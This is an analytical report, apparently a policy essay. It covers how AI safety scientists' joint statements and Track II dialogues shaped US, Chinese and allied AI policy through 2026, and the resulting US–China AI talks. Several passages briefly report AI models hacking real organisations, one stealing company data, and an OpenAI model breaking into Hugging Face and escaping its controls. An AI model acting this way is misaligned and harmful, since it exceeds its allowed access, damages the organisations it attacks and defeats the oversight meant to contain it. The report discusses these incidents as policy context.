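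This makes a Chinese scientist's signature more informative about the government and less informative about what the scientist would say if free to say anything. Yao predicted humanity's elimination at a state-run conference and met a Politburo member a year later, so the authorities evidently tolerate the message, though they may not agree with it. Observers can infer almost nothing from silence, because they cannot tell whether a Chinese expert who never criticises Beijing's support for open models approves of it or is being prudent.

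Zeng's interview with People's Daily (2026), the party's newspaper, shows how a warning can fit within the limits. He said it would be better to slow down slightly and build solid safety foundations than to rush humanity into disaster. He also praised China's official initiatives and placed special responsibility on developed countries with advanced technology. A reader in Beijing could take this as advice to China or as criticism of the United States. Fu was similarly careful when she announced CnAISDA. She appealed for cooperation on catastrophic risks but defended open-source AI, in which Chinese companies are strong, against Bengio's warnings.

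Zeng and Yao both took positions before the state did, which suggests that they have convictions of their own and enough standing to voice them. Zeng signed the pause letter in 2023, when Beijing was softening its AI rules to encourage innovation, and Yao's language in 2024 went well beyond anything Chinese leaders were saying in public.

CnAISDA presents itself differently in English and Chinese. Its website was only in English when Singer and colleagues examined it, and "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one. The English version of its founding document proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version proposes only early warnings, without thresholds.

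## Western safety-minded scientists and their governments since 2025

American, Canadian and European scientists can sign statements about AI without worrying much about how officials will react, but their governments can ignore them. The scientists' joint statements call on governments to register powerful models, require independent audits and tests before release, and agree on red lines. They also ask for about a third of AI research spending to go to safety, and many signatories want a conditional ban on superintelligence. In 2025 the United States moved away from nearly all of these measures. In 2026 it adopted voluntary versions of two or three of them, while several of its allies went further.

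### The United States, from repeal to "joint guardrails"

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Biden's order, issued in October 2023, had required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Although it did not require licences or outside audits, its reporting rule was the closest thing the United States had to the register of models that scientists had requested at Ditchley Park. Its repeal widened the gap between US policy and the scientists' proposals more than anything the administration has done since.

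Three weeks later the United States refused to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, which about 60 countries signed, including France, Canada and China. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. This widened the gap again, but mainly in tone, since the declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI and contained little on catastrophic risk. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text didn't adequately address national security. A government could have taken the scientists' warnings seriously and still had good reasons not to sign.

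The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. About 30 countries and international bodies supported the second edition, published in February 2026. The United States had supported the first edition a year earlier but declined to support this one. The report does not recommend policies, so support would not have committed Washington to anything. The refusal changed no American rules, but it meant that the administration would not endorse even a summary of the evidence.

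The gap first shrank on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Brookings, the order creates a classified process for designating "covered frontier models" and a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. It expressly rules out any compulsory licence or permit. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities.

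Six weeks before the order, scientists at the IDAIS meeting in London had called for testing before release. The order does not directly mention testing, and the only purpose it gives for the 30 days is deciding whether a model is covered. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, and gives only a consultative role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models. CAISI has had its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026. Brookings found it unclear whether the two arrangements would connect. If they do, and the companies keep cooperating, American officials will get a better look at new models than they did under Biden's reporting rule.

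On 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum that orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum penalizes companies for setting the kind of limits that Anthropic had defended in its dispute with the Department of War. A week later the government moved in the opposite direction and restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models with an export-control order, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. MacCarthy and Schonander reported in July that the government had since lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. The London signatories had wanted restricted access to the most dangerous models, and they got it for one model, although the restriction was aimed at foreigners. The episode also shows that the US government can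 impose a binding limit within days when it sees a reason to.

Trump's public statements grew more hostile after the summer, when companies disclosed that their models had hacked real organisations. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down. The next day Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces", though he accepted that some regulation was needed (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). On 14 September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). At the United Nations he promised to encourage the technology and announced that American documents would call it "super intelligence" (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026).

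On 29 September, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*) and signed an order making the new name official (The White House (2026), *Fact Sheet*). But the same day he also signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord adds that it may eventually make sense to write these steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

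The accord's external auditors are close to what the Ditchley Park signatories wanted, so the gap shrank a little further. But the signatories wanted governments to require the audits, and under the accord the auditors' findings go to a company's own directors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a self-regulatory framework.

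The renaming makes Trump's later remarks difficult to interpret. On 6 November he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty (2026), in *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). Trump uses the term for AI in general, including the chatbot on a government website, while the scientists who want superintelligence banned mean machines that far outperform people at nearly everything. He could therefore favor what he calls superintelligence and still support their ban, though nothing suggests that he does.

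At a summit in Shenzhen two weeks later, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day he said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", as quoted in jacquesthibs' *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). His latest known statement, reported on 29 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), concerns only the name. His remarks of 20 November were the closest he has come to the scientists' position, but no domestic rule has followed from them. By December 2026 the United States was nearer to the signatories' demands than a year before, though it was still behind where Biden had left it on compulsory measures.

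### Allies that disagree with Washington and with one another

The European Union is the only one of these governments with binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The rules are part of the AI Act, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can comply with them. In 2026 the EU deferred the Act's "high-risk" obligations by 16 months, according to Brookings. The delay has little to do with the scientists' main concern, because those obligations mostly cover AI used in fields such as hiring, credit and education, though critics can fairly call it a retreat.

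France took the most visible step on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, published in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and lists loss of control among the risks the framework should address. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also want to share information about serious "AI control incidents", a phrase that would not have fit in the 2025 Paris declaration.

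The declaration's commitments are much weaker than its language suggests. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no common limit that a model must not exceed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, complained that the declaration is too weak. LawZero, Bengio's safety organisation, nevertheless supported it. The two organisations want the same treaty but evidently disagree about whether a weak text is worth having.

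The United States and China did not sign the Paris declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google and Meta did not. Six weeks earlier, the chief executives of Google and Meta had signed Trump's narrower accord in Washington, promising outside audits.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc counted six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, one more than the Dutch list. The Dutch list is official and probably the better guide to which states signed. Both lists include only three of the EU's 27 members, and Germany, Italy and Spain are not among them.

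Individual governments have also changed position. On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems, and France had not signed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France hosted a declaration that praised a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the same appeal. Britain refused the 2025 Paris text but accepted the 2026 one, and now wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027 (Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026)). Canada, where Bengio works, signed both Paris texts, but its own proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued.

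The allies also cooperate with Washington on AI. In June 2026 the Netherlands, Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries issued a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The Dutch government thus joined an American programme to speed AI up and a French one to make it safer within five months, and presumably considered the two compatible.

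The table compares the scientists' main demands with policy as of early December 2026.

| Demand | United States | European Union | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register powerful models | Classified designation of covered models | Providers must notify the European Commission | No |
| Test before release | Voluntary access for up to 30 days; no tests specified | Compulsory risk assessment for the most capable models | Common evaluation framework promised |
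| Independent audits | Voluntary, reporting to company boards | Partly, through the code of practice | Where "appropriate and proportionate" |
| Red lines for what models can do | No | No | No |
| A third of AI research spending on safety | No | No | No |
| Ban on superintelligence | No | No | No |

Governments have accepted procedures, such as evaluations and incident reports, much more readily than limits. A company can submit to an evaluation and still release its model on schedule, whereas a red line might prevent the release.

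### Commissioned to report

Bengio has more formal access to governments than any other Western signatory. After its 2023 summit, Britain appointed him to chair the International AI Safety Report. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated an expert panel to advise him. He also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate. Both had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

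The UN panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. It presented its preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026, at the first session of a UN dialogue open to all 193 member states. Brookings summarises the report's central argument as being that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The panel also reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind.

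Few critics of the dialogues could deny that these scientists have access to governments. But governments had asked for a description of the problem, and the scientists' statements are mostly about remedies. The panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise its work. The International AI Safety Report makes none either, under the same restriction. Bengio can therefore tell assembled governments that control methods are falling behind, but he has to argue for red lines elsewhere. This is a Western version of the autonomy dilemma, except that he remains free to campaign in his own name.

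Because the reports make no recommendations, it is hard to tell whether governments heed them. One sign of governments' priorities comes from the consultations before the Geneva session. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power and skills) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The dialogue is due to meet only once more, in 2027, but the panel has a three-year term, so the scientists may outlast the forum they report to.

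The European Commission chose Bengio to chair the working group on technical risk mitigation for its code of practice, which is the best evidence that a government has heeded one of these scientists. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, so his group helped write rules that developers would use. He was one of several chairs, and hundreds of companies and organisations commented on the drafts. Even so, few signatories of any joint statement have come closer to writing regulation.

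Staff of the national AI institutes have another kind of access, since they can examine models before the public sees them. Some share the signatories' concerns. Paul Christiano, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. In June 2025 the administration renamed it CAISI, dropping "safety" from the title, and the June 2026 order gave the leading role to other agencies. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the institute has continued to study loss of control.

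There is little documented contact between the independent scientists and the Trump administration. Rugaber and colleagues name executives, administration officials and the Speaker of the House as guests at the White House lunch on 29 September. Academic scientists may also have been present, but no report mentions one. The closest documented contact is probably the Paris discussion that Bessent joined, because Macron said its roughly 50 participants included researchers and experts. It is not known whether any of them spoke to Bessent.

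### What moved Washington in 2026

Several things could explain why an administration that opposed AI regulation in 2025 signed orders and accords about frontier models in 2026. Some happened at different times, which helps separate their effects.

AI's new cyber capabilities best explain the June order. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. CAISI announced three new evaluation agreements in May, and Trump signed the order on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Much of the order is about cybersecurity, and two of the three agencies in charge specialise in it. The order does not mention testing for loss of control, which it probably would have done if fear of human extinction had been the main motive.

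The incidents in which models hacked real organisations cannot explain the June order, because companies disclosed them only from late July. They may well explain the September accord, but there were other pressures in the weeks before it. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken on 17–20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing development would be good, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The companies signed five weeks before congressional elections. Any of these pressures could have led to a meeting at the White House, and the public record does not show which mattered most.

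Public opinion explains the change in federal policy less well than the headlines suggest. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll already wanted superintelligence held back until it was shown to be safe, yet federal policy did not change for months. Politicians may not have seen voters' concern as urgent until there had been an election and a series of alarming incidents.

The executives have a stronger claim to have influenced the accord, because they attended the meeting and the accord consists of promises that only they could make. But they disagreed about the danger. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who sat to Trump's right during the lunch, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had both played down fears of runaway AI. Given that split and the executives' shared dislike of regulation, an accord based on self-policing is about what one would expect.

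The scientists' advocacy was fairly constant from 2023 onwards, and the gap grew throughout 2025 despite it, so advocacy alone cannot explain the change. It could still plausibly have had indirect effects. When officials suddenly wanted a response to Mythos, early access to models was a familiar idea, partly because scientists had been promoting it for years. But CAISI's predecessor had signed early-access agreements in 2024, so officials could also have taken the idea from those.

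The other indirect route runs through the companies. Amodei and Altman had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside Bengio and Hinton, so a warning from them is not wholly independent of the scientists' warnings. The scientists also helped shape how people understood the incidents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) presented Mythos and the summer's hacking as steps towards the disaster that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had predicted in a book a year earlier. Congressman Brad Sherman had held up that earlier book in Congress in January. Without such arguments, politicians might have treated the incidents as ordinary security failures. Early drafts of the June order, or testimony from the officials who wrote it, would show whether anyone had the scientists' proposals in mind, but neither is public.

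### Why governments turned the remedies down

The American government had heard of the scientists' remedies, and Trump and his allies gave reasons for rejecting them. Trump said that governing AI together with Xi would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but opposed a moratorium, arguing that the United States would lose the race to China. The administration also argued that new rules were unnecessary. Trump pointed to the Justice Department as an existing guardrail, and he has called the idea that AI threatens humanity a "hoax".

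Competition with China is the most serious of these reasons. If the United States slowed down alone, the most powerful systems might soon belong to a government that Americans trust even less than their own companies. Someone can take the risk of catastrophe seriously and still oppose slowing down alone for this reason. Trump has also claimed that winning the race would help deal with the risks, presumably because the leading country could set the terms for everyone else.

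The argument about innovation is more widely shared. The EU presented its delay to the AI Act as simplification that would help European companies compete, and Canada's AI minister said in 2025 that the country should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. Officials who want the economic benefits of AI have to weigh a fairly certain cost to companies now against a catastrophe whose probability experts dispute.

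The scientists answer the first argument by asking mostly for limits that would apply to both countries, so that neither would slow down alone. They also dispute Trump's slogan that "whoever wins AI wins", because a country that builds a system it cannot control has not won anything. But such limits depend on each country being able to check that the other is complying. The signatories at Venice asked for research on verification because the methods did not yet exist, and an official who expects China to cheat can reasonably refuse to rely on them.

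## Former negotiators, dialogue participants and the official US–China talks

In a small poll, American officials who have negotiated with China were less hopeful about agreements on AI than people in the unofficial dialogues. Kimmel, the former diplomat who put the number of those dialogues at 12, published his poll in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The two governments have since restarted talks on AI, so both groups' expectations, and the earlier agreements between scientists, can be compared with what officials have taken up.

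### Thirteen people and twelve topics

Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for a government dialogue on AI safety. Seven respondents were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked in Track II dialogues or on AI safety. He took some topics from a paper by Siddiqui and colleagues on promising subjects for US–China dialogues, and others from news coverage of the planned talks.

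Each topic received two scores from 1 to 5. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress on the topic, given the many ways such dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable, though the Track II group thought the topics more urgent. They differed more over feasibility. The former officials put feasibility above 50% for only two topics: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already agreed a statement, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

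Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that AI models help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists
- nuclear risk

Only nuclear risk is on both lists. The other three top-ranked items scored below 50% among the former officials, so high scores for value or the Track II group's optimism must have raised their ranking. Fixing open-source software scored above 50% but is not among the top-ranked items, probably because respondents thought it practical but less important. It is unclear how Kimmel converted a five-point scale into percentages. An average of 2.8 could be above or below 50%, depending on whether 50% means 2.5 (half of 5) or 3 (the midpoint between 1 and 5).

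The former officials had reasons for their pessimism. Kimmel lists talks that stopped because of unrelated crises, such as NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the collision of an American EP-3 surveillance plane with a Chinese jet. He also recalls that both governments promised in 2015 not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise did not last, and neither side trusted the other to judge what counted as intent. A red line on what an AI system can do would avoid that problem, because evaluators could test the system without guessing at anyone's motives, though they would still need access to it.

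### What the poll can show

Thirteen people are too few to measure the gap between the groups on any single topic. Suppose that scores within each group have a standard deviation σ of one point. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

σ × √(1/7 + 1/6) ≈ 0.56 points.

With groups this small, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 1.2 points, which is large on a 1-to-5 scale. The Track II group scored higher on nearly all twelve topics, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the same six people gave all of the group's scores. Two respondents who tend to give high scores could raise its average on every topic.

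The main problem is how Kimmel chose his respondents, and a larger sample drawn in the same way would not solve it. He found the former officials through his professional contacts, and the Track II group through his contacts and their referrals. People who know him may share his view that careful talks are worth trying. The former officials were all American, and apparently no Chinese official took part. The poll therefore can't show whether Beijing considers the same topics feasible, which matters at least as much as what Washington thinks.

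Even if the gap is real, it has several possible explanations. Hopeful people may be more likely to join a Track II dialogue. Years of official negotiation may make people less hopeful. Track II participants may also know something that former officials don't, since they have recently heard Chinese experts discuss AI, while some of the officials negotiated about other subjects a decade ago. Or the participants may never have had to get a hostile ministry to agree to a text, and so underestimate how hard it is.

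Some people belong to both groups, including Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, who are both former US officials. They sound neither naive nor defeated. Hass told Edelman in the Brookings podcast that progress in their dialogue had been "very jagged", as some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and then things suddenly improved. Someone who attended only the bad meetings might reasonably give a topic a score of 2.

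Former officials also disagree about what talks are for. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that several think AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. On this view, a dialogue could be worth having even if it never produced an agreement, so an official could give a topic a low score for feasibility and still want it on the agenda.

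### A study that could separate selection from experience

A better study would start with two lists, one of everyone who had taken part in official US–China talks on technology or security, and one of everyone invited to an AI dialogue, including those who declined. Researchers would choose people at random from both lists and promise them anonymity. To detect a difference of half a point, with the same standard deviation as before, they would need about 64 people in each group. The first four IDAIS meetings had 58 different signatories, so there are probably enough people to ask. Chinese officials would be the hardest to recruit, and researchers might have to use retired ones instead.

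The timing of the questions would matter more than their number. Researchers would question dialogue participants when they were invited and again after a year of meetings, and officials before and after their first negotiation. If future dialogue participants were more hopeful than officials before attending any meetings, selection would explain at least part of the gap. If the two groups started out equally hopeful and diverged later, experience would be the better explanation. Organisers with more suitable candidates than places could also fill some places by lottery, so that researchers could compare those who got a place with those who did not.

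Finding out which group was right would also require respondents to estimate the probability of specific events, such as the two governments publishing a shared method for testing whether models help people make biological weapons by the end of 2027. A standard way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event did not happen, someone who gave it a 70% chance would score 0.49, and someone who gave it 20% would score 0.04. Average scores over a few dozen questions would show whether the hopeful or the pessimistic respondents had forecast more accurately.

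### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

No such study exists, but the official talks offer a rougher test. The first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Hass called it "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which had left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda and outcome. His account is probably second-hand, as he was at Brookings by then, but others describe much the same problem. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

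The former international lawyer who writes Geopolitechs reported at the time that the Chinese team included officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. But the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the team, rather than its arms-control department, which usually negotiates on global AI governance. This suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington. The team probably included people who could have discussed model testing if their instructions had allowed it.

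The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, which probably meant surveillance and disinformation. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides agreed only that AI brought opportunities and risks and needed global governance. Both called the meeting constructive and said they wanted to continue, but they held no further talks on AI risk for two years.

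By then, participants in the unofficial dialogues had agreed on much more, including a register of powerful models, five red lines and human control of nuclear weapons. But agreement among the scientists was a poor predictor of what their governments would discuss. Senior Chinese officials had reportedly welcomed the red lines enthusiastically only two months before the Geneva meeting, yet no account of the meeting mentions them.

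A wider group of experts would have predicted the Geneva talks better. The Geopolitechs writer had attended several discussions of AI governance in the months before Geneva. American experts there mostly wanted to know whether China took existential risks seriously, while most Chinese experts cared more about export controls and China's right to develop AI. Some of the Chinese experts thought China was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had to carry out safety evaluations while American companies made voluntary promises. The officials in Geneva repeated this disagreement almost exactly. This is one observer's impression, but it is the best evidence that IDAIS's agreement in Beijing partly reflected who attended.

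The Geneva meeting may still have had some effect. Concordia AI's newsletter, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), credits it with producing the presidents' nuclear statement that November. That probably overstates the meeting's role, since other channels and motives also lay behind the statement, but the official talks did put AI risk on both governments' agendas. Nuclear risk is also one of the two topics that Kimmel's former officials considered feasible, though they rated it after the presidents had already agreed on it once, so their rating is little evidence of foresight.

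### The second attempt, in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to set up a new government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's announcement gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, by about 10 July.

The official US–China talks on AI began in September as part of the trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI as one subject of consultations on economic and trade issues. A few days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Securities Times' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The Americans used these talks to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

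Xi's state visit to Washington followed. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Within hours, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", named using Trump's preferred term for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. According to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications. This roughly met the low bar Kimmel had set for the summit, which was to affirm the need for talks and show that the May announcement had led to something.

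In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States had begun work on a new AI dialogue with China at Trump's direction. He did not report a meeting, but several headlines that month announced that the dialogue had started. Sputnik's Chinese-language report, for example, which was based on the speech, said that the two countries were launching a new round of AI talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) drew on Bessent's prepared remarks, which are the fullest American statement of the agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", and he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

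Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Public accounts don't make clear whether the exchange promised for November took place, there or separately. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both sides might want to start with something easy. New American restrictions on advanced AI chips had caused more friction just before the meeting. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

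### Who runs the talks

Economic officials seem to have taken over from the diplomats and security officials who led in 2024. Bessent has spoken for the American side throughout, and he met Vice Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in the economic talks, before the September summit, according to CBS News' *Bessent meets with Chinese counterpart ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Neither government seems to have formally named a head for the new dialogue, but Bessent and He are the most likely choices.

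China's foreign ministry has strongly hinted that it is not responsible for the dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). But she may just have been avoiding an awkward question, since the two sides might not have settled on a date.

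The change makes the Chinese scientists' access less valuable, because that access is strongest at the foreign ministry. Their most promising route now is probably their safety association's reported link to the planning agency, which He Lifeng used to run. The best-connected American participants in the military dialogues know the Pentagon and the National Security Council much better than the Treasury.

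The Track II dialogue on the digital economy deals much less with catastrophe but may be closer to the new talks. It is convened by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, where Bessent gave his November speech. Its participants had called for official talks on AI safety, and Xu Lin, who led the Chinese delegation in 2025, also used to work at the planning agency. The committee often hosts speeches by officials, so the venue is not evidence that Bessent had read the participants' agreement, but few Track II organisers hear a cabinet secretary describe the agenda of the matching official talks.

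Public accounts name no one below Bessent and He Lifeng, so it is not known whether anyone from the unofficial dialogues joined either delegation in 2026. Governments could also consult outsiders without adding them to a delegation. Kimmel notes that Washington asked for public comments on its new Board of Trade with China after the May summit, and recommends the same for AI so that companies and scientists could share what they know. Singer wants American officials to work closely with frontier developers, partly to avoid giving away trade secrets when discussing how to test models.

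Including AI in the trade talks also brings back the 2024 problem of keeping export controls separate from AI safety. Kimmel thinks export controls should stay in economic channels, away from a dialogue on safety. Singer, who wants the two governments to discuss tests for extreme risks, warns against any deal that offers China chips in return for safety promises. The separation they both want will be harder to keep if the same officials handle tariffs, chips and AI safety in the same week.

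### What reached the agenda

The table compares the unofficial agreements that existed by May 2024 with the subjects of the official talks.

| Topic | Unofficial agreement by May 2024 | Geneva, 2024 | Official talks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Brookings–Tsinghua understanding | None reported; presidents agreed on it six months later | "Human judgment" over AI in general |
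| Testing models before release | IDAIS wanted developers to show that models would not cross red lines | Americans came to discuss extreme risks | Exchange of best practices expected |
| Red lines for AI systems | Five, from IDAIS in Beijing | None reported | None reported |
| Register of powerful models | IDAIS, Ditchley Park | None reported | None reported |
| Misuse by non-state actors | Partly, through the red line on weapons | Americans complained of misuse by China | Bessent's stated aim in May |
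| Warnings about AI incidents | None known | None reported | Channel agreed in September |
| Export controls | Not part of the IDAIS demands | China objected to them | Same trade channel as AI |

The official agenda of 2026 is much closer to the unofficial one than the Geneva agenda was. Both now include testing, misuse by non-state actors and human control in some form. The governments have taken up the subjects on which they can exchange information and left out those that would limit what their companies build.

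Some of the newer ideas also circulated in Track II before officials adopted them. On 12 May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian, Edelman's counterpart at Tsinghua, published four proposals for cooperation: exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, exercises based on imaginary incidents, talks on terminology, and ways to communicate about real incidents. The first and last are now on the official agenda. Xiao had warned that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, which is close to Bessent's worry about misunderstandings.

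This order of events is consistent with ideas passing from the unofficial dialogues to the official talks, but it is weak evidence. The American side proposed the alert system in September, after a summer in which several companies admitted that their models had hacked real organisations. Officials who had read about those incidents probably did not need a Tsinghua scholar to suggest a hotline. Misuse by non-state actors had also become an obvious concern once Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find software flaws. Track II probably helped by making these ideas familiar to both sides, so neither had to wonder whether a proposal was a trick.

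The two governments still disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Two days after the summit, Xinhua reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, had said China was ready to continue the dialogue but had stressed the central role of the United Nations. The audits that IDAIS proposed would need more trust than either position allows. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, wrote in May that China would exchange testing methods as an equal but would not submit to frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

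The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but its design is mostly unknown. The White House did not define an incident. By 17 November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The threshold for an alert would determine whether the channel would be used at all. If only threats to national security count, the theft of several hundred rows of company data by one of Anthropic's models would almost certainly not have triggered an alert. The much more serious break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model might have, but only if the US government had been willing to tell Beijing that an American model had escaped its controls.

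Kimmel's former officials have seen such channels fail. In 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the two militaries' crisis hotline, but the Chinese side did not connect the call. By regularly reporting minor incidents to each other, both governments would get some practice and find out whether the other side answers before they face a serious incident.

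## Cold War scientists: when a like-minded circle changed state policy

The AI dialogues are too recent to show whether experts who already agree with one another can change what rival governments do. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where Soviet, American and other scientists have discussed nuclear weapons since 1957, have a much longer record. Scientists from this circle helped open a Soviet nuclear test site to American instruments in 1986. They may also have helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, though the evidence for this is weaker.

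### Who went to Pugwash

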